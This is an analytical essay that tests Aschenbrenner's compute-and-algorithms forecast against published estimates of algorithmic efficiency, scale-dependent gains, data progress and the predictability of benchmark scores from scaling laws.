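Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. A rate as low as 1.1 times a year is also hard to reconcile with individual cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI infers an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year from how scores on that exam rise with compute. At 1.1 times a year, five years of progress would have been equivalent to less than a doubling of compute.

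So the full ninefold correction is probably too large, but the basic problem remains for nearly every estimate from existing models. The Llama families reduce it because their developer held the methods fixed within each family. Large experiments that vary methods and compute separately would reduce it further, but they are expensive.

### Ho's best guess and the pooled estimate

Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work. In his review, he still gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. He bases this on quite different methods that all allow for rapid progress, on similar rates in image recognition, and on cases like gpt-oss-20b. Unlike the 2024 study's figure, his estimate covers post-training as well as pretraining. He cautions that he might give a different number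 on another day.

He also gives a reason to doubt that efficiency improves 10 times a year. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Better data may account for much of the difference in efficiency, and some improvements may save more compute at larger scales.

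Tadepalli estimates a much lower rate, 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This is a weighted average of four earlier estimates. Half the weight is on the inference savings from *The Price of Progress*, because Tadepalli wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. The average is therefore a poor substitute for training efficiency in Aschenbrenner's sum. One of the other three estimates leaves out any gain that grows with scale, which also lowers the average. Tadepalli also gives a rate from a study of time horizons by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, equivalent to about 3.6 times a year with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 37.

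The table converts the main estimates into orders of magnitude over four years by multiplying the logarithm of the annual rate by four. Most of the ranges are 95 percent intervals, but the range for inference prices is a 90 percent interval on GPQA Diamond alone, Ho's is an 80 percent interval based on judgement, and Scher's two numbers are the median and the weighted average.

| Source | What it measures | Rate per year | Orders of magnitude in four years |
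|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, images, one fixed score | 1.7× | 0.9 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, images | 2.5× (1.4–8) | 1.6 (0.6–3.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, text prediction | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) | 1.7 (1.0–3.2) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference, open-weight models | 3× (1.5–6.8) | 1.9 (0.8–3.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training, gains shared by all developers | 3.5× | 2.2 |
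| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining, time horizons | 3.6× (2–37) | 2.2 (1.2–6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, most capable models | 6× (1–50) | 3.1 (0–6.8) |
| Ho's 2026 review | All training, best guess | 10× (2–50) | 4.0 (1.2–6.8) |
| Scher | Training, catching up | 16× to 60× | 4.8 to 7.1 |

### What this does to the count

Ho's 80 percent interval for algorithmic progress spans 5.6 orders of magnitude over four years. That is about twice the 2 to 3 orders of magnitude that Aschenbrenner expected physical compute to add by the end of 2027, and about as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6. If compute adds 2 orders of magnitude, the four-year total ranges from 3.2 at the bottom of Ho's interval to 8.8 at the top.

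It would be a mistake to compare those totals directly with his size for the first jump, because that size also includes a guess about algorithms. Aschenbrenner's central figure for them was 1.5 orders of magnitude, or three years at his rate. If algorithms really improve faster than he thought, and did so before GPT-4 too, the first jump was larger and the second has more to match. With g now standing for orders of magnitude of algorithmic gain per year, the comparison is:

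first jump = 3.75 + 3g

second jump = 2 + 4g

The next table shows this calculation for several rates. The third column uses the same rate for both jumps, and the last column assumes that efficiency tripled each year before GPT-4 and that the rate changed afterwards.

| Rate after GPT-4 | Second jump (orders of magnitude) | Relative to first jump, same rate in both | Relative to first jump, 3× before GPT-4 |
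|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (after Whitfill's correction) | 2.2 | 56% | 42% |
| 2× | 3.2 | 69% | 62% |
| 3× | 3.9 | 75% | 75% |
| 10× | 6.0 | 89% | 116% |
| 50× | 8.8 | 99% | 170% |

If algorithmic efficiency has improved at a constant rate, the forecast is less uncertain than the rate itself, because the second jump would be between about half the size of the first and the same size, whatever the rate. The second jump can be much larger than the first only if algorithmic progress has sped up.

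Nobody has shown clearly that algorithmic progress has sped up. The 2024 study tested for a change in the rate at various dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of one, though it had too little data to detect a modest change. Ho thinks progress may have accelerated with the recent growth of post-training, but the data on post-training compute are too sparse to show a trend. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year for post-training alone, without giving any reasoning. Combining that with 3 times a year for pretraining would give 9 times a year, close to Ho's best guess.

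What Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling accounts for part of any such acceleration. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold, or one order of magnitude, on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A forecaster who raises the assumed rate of improvement from 3 times a year to 10 has already included that gain, so adding unhobbling separately counts it twice.

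## Whether algorithmic gains can be added to compute gains

Aschenbrenner adds the orders of magnitude from better algorithms to the orders of magnitude from more compute. This works if an improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so a method that halves the compute for a small training run must also halve it for a run a million times larger. Some improvements do this, but the most valuable ones seem to cut compute by a larger factor as training runs grow.

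### When the curves are not parallel

On the graph of performance against training compute, a scale-independent improvement shifts the line to the left, so the compute multiplier is the same at every scale. A scale-dependent improvement changes the line's slope. If the new line is steeper, the two lines spread apart, and the multiplier depends on where you measure it.

Suppose two methods both score 20 points at 10²⁰ FLOP. Each further order of magnitude of compute adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one:

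New method at 10²² FLOP: 50 points. The old method needs 10²³ FLOP, so A = 10.

New method at 10²⁴ FLOP: 80 points. The old method needs 10²⁶ FLOP, so A = 100.

A company that scales the new method from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP gains three orders of magnitude of effective compute. Two come from actual compute and one seems to come from algorithms, even though its researchers invented nothing in the meantime. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes this as continuing to benefit from a one-time switch. A statistician who assumes that the old and new methods have parallel scaling curves would record the extra order of magnitude as a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

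The result also depends on the baseline. A stays at 1 if it is measured against the new method itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a realistic example, using mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to a pre-Transformer design, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that better algorithms shift the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress might also change the slope, but leave the question for future work.

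### The experiments behind scale dependence

The main evidence for scale dependence comes from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the inventions that could explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers began with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. No single modern part reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of 4, and most reduced it by much less. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and newer schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps reduced it by less than 5 percent.

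The savings didn't multiply either. Measured separately, four of the changes should have saved a combined factor of 3.4, but together they saved a factor of 1.3. So even algorithmic gains don't always add to each other on a log scale, let alone to compute gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer at different scales with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time while keeping a running memory. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and somewhat smaller LSTMs. A revised version of the paper gives these fits for the prediction error at compute C:

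Transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the error falls faster for the Transformer as compute grows, because the Transformer has the larger exponent. It was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

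The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data. They calculated the reduction in compute from published formulas instead of training models. The older rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which favours more parameters, does about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 2 × 10²³ FLOP the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by nearly a factor of 10.

To get a total, they extended these results to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their estimate of the compute behind notable models in 2025, and added a figure from the literature for mixture-of-experts models:

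| Change | Saving at 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 846× | 2.9 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | nearly 10× | 1.0 |
| Mixture of experts | about 2× | 0.3 |
| Other changes they tested | about 1.3× | 0.1 |
| Total | 21,400× | 4.3 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 91 percent of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that much of this gain depends on the growth of compute. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have saved a factor of only 155, or 2.2 orders of magnitude instead of 4.3.

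### How far the result stretches

The largest Transformers in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the total relies on extending a straight line by more than five orders of magnitude. GPT-4's training compute is another two orders of magnitude higher. The LSTM runs stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP. An LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, so even the figure of 26 involves some extrapolation.

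Small errors in the slopes become large errors in the total over such a distance. The original version of the paper put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, and the revision lowered it to 3,360-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the revised total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which hides any advantage Transformers have on longer texts. Anson Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, calls the extrapolation heroic and doesn't want to rely too heavily on a single paper, but he thinks it considerably strengthens the case for scale dependence.

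The headline number overstates how much the finding weakens Aschenbrenner's first sum. His count begins with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the largest item in the table, the switch to that architecture. The remaining changes reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 25, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is well within his range of 1 to 2 for the algorithmic gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

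Even that may be slightly high. The tenfold saving from the Chinchilla rule is for a developer who followed the Kaplan rule exactly, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about three times as much text as that rule prescribes. For GPT-3's actual 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the same formulas give about a threefold saving, which is Aschenbrenner's own figure.

His forward projection is more open to doubt because it extends a historical rate. If much of that rate came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers and then scaling them up, it is weak evidence of how quickly companies can improve on the Transformer.

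Mixture of experts may be a source of continuing gains. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage over ordinary Transformers grows with compute. The studies disagree on how large the advantage is, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

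Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) is the best-known argument for this view. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they process the text heavily, tailor it to the tasks they care about, and have other models write some of it. They also pay a lot for data, and Surge AI, which sells it, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, such as reinforcement learning that works and new optimisers, which are the procedures that adjust a model's parameters.

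To test the idea directly, Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipe and dataset. They used one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe. They trained each model with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

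It is unclear whether the gains from newer recipes and newer datasets can be added. Patel and Han could explain 88 percent of the variation in scores by giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points and adding them. But if the compute savings multiplied, the newest recipe and newest dataset together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 44. Patel and Han estimate a combined saving of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to a factor of 15 over six years. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute savings only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

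The savings from better data may shrink with scale. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can learn from almost anything, and it needs far more text than strict filters leave. Patel and Han raise this possibility, and Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In that case the lines on the graph converge or cross, and small experiments overstate the gain at the frontier.

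Model-written data and distillation create a different problem for the sum. Developers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the compute used to train the larger model shows up in A as an algorithmic improvement instead of in C. Leading companies may benefit from this too. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, one of its leading reasoning models, from GPT-4.5. But distillation can't fully explain fast measured progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also found fast progress.

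### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the progress since 2018 into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer and the correct balance of parameters and data, he guesses that these saved less than a factor of 10 in total.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
- Engineering for particular hardware, such as keeping chips busy or using less precise arithmetic.
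- Better data, including work by paid experts and distillation.
- Changes that efficiency doesn't capture, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, long reasoning, images and tools.

Engineering work can lead a forecaster to count the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, buys many more chips, and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40 percent. Its engineers then restore the 60 percent. They may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumed 60 percent utilisation when estimating training compute has already counted it. The same thing happens when a new chip supports less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training method to use it. Byrnes suspects that such double counting helps explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put algorithmic progress at about 4-fold a year. Gains from utilisation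 are also limited, since no company can use more than 100 percent of its chips' peak speed.

Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests this split:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data)

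Excluding hardware, the saving is a factor of 100, or 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, a little over half of Aschenbrenner's rate. The factor of 600 comes from reported costs, but Byrnes guessed the four factors to show that his account is plausible. He stresses that he has no experience of training language models. The example also holds performance at GPT-2's level, so it doesn't measure how much the same methods save in much larger runs.

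### Whether finding improvements takes large compute

Researchers with little compute may never notice an improvement that helps only at large scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) studied this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, until compute is large.

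They estimated from published results that the largest gains, a factor of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, were compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements they reviewed each reduced the FLOP needed by less than a factor of 2.

They also trained GPT-2 models of two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without several improvements. The table gives the factor by which each change reduced the training compute needed. A factor below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

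| Change | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Three independent changes together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Attention is the mechanism by which a Transformer relates each token to the others, and both scale-dependent changes are versions of it that use less compute. Their effect improved with model size, as expected, but only from harmful to roughly neutral, so the experiment never reached a scale at which they helped. The gains from the scale-independent changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so by the paper's definition these changes look scale-dependent too. The experiment tested only two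 small model sizes, which is too few to tell whether either trend continues.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same research, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer fits this conclusion poorly. By Sanderson and colleagues' own figures, its inventors trained the basic version with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of what GPT-4 used, and matched a translation system that had needed 23 times as much. So an improvement can be most valuable at enormous scale and still be demonstrated in a modest experiment.

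The Chinchilla correction fits Josephson's claim better. Byrnes notes that the old rule did little harm until training runs were huge, and that finding the mistake required many large runs. According to Ho's review, Alex Paino, a developer of GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Companies therefore need large experiments partly to reject such ideas.

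Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are close to frontier scale. Josephson replies that the experiments now called small are larger than they used to be. A leading company's small experiment may now use hundreds of H100s, more than most academic groups can use for anything. If so, progress doesn't require a constant supply of frontier-sized runs, but small experiments still have to grow as frontier runs do.

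### What happens to the forecast

A small change to the sum shows what scale dependence does to it. Let c be the yearly growth in training compute and g the yearly gain from new methods that help equally at every scale, both in orders of magnitude. Let s be the extra efficiency, also in orders of magnitude, that existing methods gain from each order of magnitude of compute. Then:

yearly growth in effective compute = c + s × c + g

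A forecaster who assumes parallel lines sees only the sum of the last two terms and calls it algorithmic progress. If compute and algorithms each grow at Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5, and s is 0.4, roughly the advantage of the Transformer's slope over the LSTM's, then existing methods supply 0.2 of the 0.5 algorithmic gain as companies scale them up, and new methods supply the other 0.3.

| Compute growth per year | Simple sum | With scale dependence |
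|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If compute keeps growing at the old rate, the simple sum gives the right total even though its split between compute and algorithms is wrong. The largest training runs have grown by about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year since GPT-4, so scale dependence alone is not a reason to lower the projection for 2027. If companies run short of chips or money, however, algorithmic gains would slow along with compute, and a forecaster who had treated the two as independent would expect too much. Nobody has measured s for the methods that companies use today, so the size of the error is unknown.

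*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a more extreme version:

E = min(A, C) × C

In this model, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute stops growing, effective compute can never exceed C², however good the algorithms become. The paper nevertheless keeps the ordinary product of A and C as its main model, and suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their companies were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and past experience doesn't show how many such methods exist.

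Forethought argues that scale dependence could even raise a forecast. A method that saves a factor of 3 in compute today might save a factor of 100 in the larger runs of a few years from now, and those runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. Large gains are also hard to miss, since even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. These points are reasons to be less sure that future algorithmic progress will resemble past progress, but they aren't evidence that it will speed up, and it could also be slower.

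The best evidence that algorithms can advance without much more compute comes from Ho, who points out that models improved considerably in the year before his review while training compute grew little. That is hard to explain if most gains come from scaling up a few old inventions, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. If he is right, part of A would keep growing during a chip shortage for as long as companies can keep finding, buying or generating better data.

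## Why equal steps in compute need not bring equal steps in capability

Even if effective compute grows as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, his forecast still needs each order of magnitude to improve models by about as much as the one before. His evidence is that models get better "predictably, reliably" with scale. This can mean that prediction error falls along a regular curve, that test scores rise along a regular curve, or that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of useful ability. The evidence is strong for prediction error, mixed for test scores and nearly absent for useful ability, which has no agreed measure.

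### Prediction error

The error in scaling laws is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. An error of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 percent.

In its simplest form, the law is:

L = a × C^(−b)

L is the error, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Kaplan and colleagues put b at about 0.05, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all later studies get about the same value when they fit this form. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which is a cut of 11 percent. If the error starts at 1, five orders of magnitude reduce it as follows:

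| Orders of magnitude added | Error | Reduction from this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.631 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.069 |

Each order of magnitude of compute cuts the error by the same percentage, but the absolute cut shrinks. The first five orders of magnitude reduce the error by 0.438, and the next five reduce it by 0.246, a little over half as much. Halving the error takes 0.301 / 0.05, or about six orders of magnitude, which is a million times the compute. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the whole jump from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 is five orders of magnitude.

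The simple law can't hold forever, because it would eventually let a model predict text perfectly. Later laws therefore add a floor:

L = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

L∞ is the irreducible error, which no model can remove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives its value in the Chinchilla law as about 1.69. At that loss, even a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of only 18 percent.

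Returns to compute look worse if you count the whole error than if you count only the part above the floor, which is the part a better model could remove. In the fit that Gundlach and colleagues made for small Transformers, the floor is 1.9 and b is 0.093. The error is about 3.7 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and half of that is below the floor, so no amount of compute could halve it. But the part above the floor keeps falling slowly, by 19 percent with each order of magnitude of compute, so it halves with every 1,700-fold increase.

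Whichever form is right, prediction error changes very regularly with compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to accurately predict the model's final error on a body of internal code. This prediction extrapolated over four orders of magnitude, nearly as far as Aschenbrenner's. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating such a law as a local description of the data, since different experiments give different slopes.

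### Ord's objection

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the same numbers show very poor returns. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the error. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute needed grows with the 20th power of accuracy. The data needed grows with the 11th power and the number of parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that steeply. Ord thinks the well-known graphs hide this, because both axes are logarithmic and the range of each is chosen so that the line runs from corner to corner. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the error once more would take another million times the compute, and that a further halving after that would probably be infeasible.

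Ord also argues that better algorithms don't change how steeply the compute needed rises with accuracy. They divide the compute needed by about three each year, but each further gain in accuracy still multiplies it by as much as before. This holds for methods that save the same factor of compute at every scale. Transformers seem to be an exception, since their error fell faster with compute than that of LSTMs.

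Ord's argument is hard to dispute as a claim about cost, but Aschenbrenner already accounts for it, since anyone who counts in orders of magnitude assumes that each step takes ten times the resources of the one before. Ord gives a good reason to think that companies can't afford many more steps, and Aschenbrenner agrees. But Ord does not show that the gain in capability from a step will be disappointing once a company has paid for it. He agrees that progress over time has been impressive, and he concedes that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures do. He thinks the scaling laws excited people like Dario Amodei because a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it.

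A small drop in error might also bring a large gain in ability, because the error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation, and that a better model raises the probability of getting that token right from 1 percent to 90 percent. The error on those tokens falls by 4.5 and the model becomes useful for arithmetic, but the average error falls by only 0.045, which is less than 2 percent if the average was 2.5.

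The same drop of 0.045 could also come from slightly better guesses about spelling and punctuation, which nobody would notice. Average error doesn't show which kind of improvement occurred. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) names this averaging as one of two main obstacles to predicting test scores from error.

### From error to test scores

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the two steps researchers usually take to predict test scores. They fit one curve that relates compute to error, often measured on the test questions themselves, and a second curve that relates error to the score. The second curve is usually S-shaped, so equal reductions in error bring small gains in score, then large gains, then small ones again. While the error is high, the model does little better than guessing. In the middle, it becomes able to answer many questions at about the same time. Near the top,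 only the hardest and the badly written questions are left.

Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that, for test scores, "it's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". He relies mainly on OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on coding problems.

OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in the language Python. For each problem, it estimated the share of a model's attempts that passed the tests, took the logarithm of that share, and averaged over the problems. The result followed a power law:

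−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. OpenAI fitted the law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training ended. It had left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one in the published graph. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

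This is good evidence that some test scores are predictable, but it is narrower than Aschenbrenner suggests. The graph covers six orders of magnitude, but the prediction extrapolated across only three. The method also requires problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore can't predict abilities that the smaller models lack altogether, which matter most when forecasting a new kind of worker. OpenAI says in the same report that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had got worse with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

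### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Hindsight Neglect is part of a longer dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that therefore could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. Arithmetic was the standard example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a big jump in arithmetic between the version with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion. Only the larger one could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers.

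If abilities do appear this way, equal steps in compute can't bring equal steps in ability. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and scores only when all five are right, its chance of scoring is about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 60 to 90 percent, that chance jumps from 8 to 59 percent.

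"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in capability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jump into a smooth rise. Keeping the strict scoring but asking many more questions showed that the small models scored slightly above chance, as the paper's formula predicts. In the BIG-Bench task collection, more than 92 percent of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Stricter scoring also produced apparent emergent abilities in image models.

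The explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam during training. It reports that scores stayed flat until the error fell below a certain level and then rose, even when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability of the correct answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. It also argues against giving partial credit for digits. An answer of 9,412 instead of 2,412 has three of four digits right but is off by 7,000.

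The last objection matters most for forecasting. A smooth measure can help predict when a jump will come, but people usually need the whole answer to be right. An automated researcher has to finish the project, so judging its work is much closer to requiring an exact match than to counting correct digits.

### One model on four scales

How much a model appears to improve depends heavily on the scale used to measure its capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a mistake on 32 percent of the steps in a task, and that each order of magnitude of effective compute halves that rate. If one mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is (1 − error rate)ⁿ.

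| Orders of magnitude added | Mistakes per step | Number of halvings | Task length finished half the time | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0 | 1.8 steps | 0.04% |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 4.0 steps | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 2 | 8.3 steps | 19% |
| 3 | 4% | 3 | 17 steps | 44% |
| 4 | 2% | 4 | 34 steps | 67% |
| 5 | 1% | 5 | 69 steps | 82% |

All the columns describe the same model. Mistakes per step fall by less each time, with reductions shrinking from 16 percentage points to 1, while the number of halvings rises in a straight line. Task length roughly doubles each time, and success on the 20-step task rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

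Aschenbrenner's premise holds exactly for the halvings column and for no other. A forecaster who is free to look for "the right log-log graph" will often find a straight line, so finding one is weak evidence about ability. The line is still useful for prediction, because a forecaster can extend it and convert the result back into success rates, but the conversion magnifies mistakes. On a task of 100 steps, a model that errs on 2 percent of steps succeeds 13 percent of the time, and one that errs on 1 percent succeeds 37 percent of the time, so a forecast that is off by one halving of the error rate gets the success rate wrong by almost a factor of three.

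### Newer attempts to predict scores

Since 2025, researchers have had some success at predicting scores from compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that one formula, very close to OpenAI's, fits twelve popular benchmarks:

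−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, corrected for guessing, and A and α differ between benchmarks. The formula produces an S-shaped curve without a separate step for error, so mistakes in one step can't compound in the next. When fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, it predicted the scores of larger models with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

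However, the larger models used at most 6.7 times as much compute, or 0.8 orders of magnitude more. Aschenbrenner extrapolates over about six times as many orders of magnitude. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed and, when fitting the formula, left out runs that scored within five points of guessing.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is less encouraging. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved predictably with scale. On the others, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Details of the set-up could change the result. One test of common sense showed an irregular pattern in one laboratory's results and a clean trend in another's, although both had trained models on the same text. The 39 percent figure is probably too pessimistic here, because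 the paper looked for a straight line after a simple transformation and counted S-shaped rises as irregular.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to both the right answer and the few wrong answers on offer, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary scaling laws describe only the probability of the right answer, so they can't predict the score on their own.

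*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that learns from the training histories of public models how scores tend to develop. On 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.0 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for S-shaped curves. This helps developers predict how a training run will turn out, but a network trained on the histories of existing models has no obvious advantage in predicting the scores of models far beyond them.

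A more fundamental limit is that most of these results hold the training data fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding that two models with the same error have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design, as long as they trained on the same data. Between GPT-2 and today's models, developers changed the data constantly, and better data may have been the largest source of algorithmic progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can also shift scores a lot without any change in pretraining compute, and therefore estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average. So the regularities are most reliable within a single developer's experiments, but a forecast from 2019 to 2027 spans many changes of data and method.

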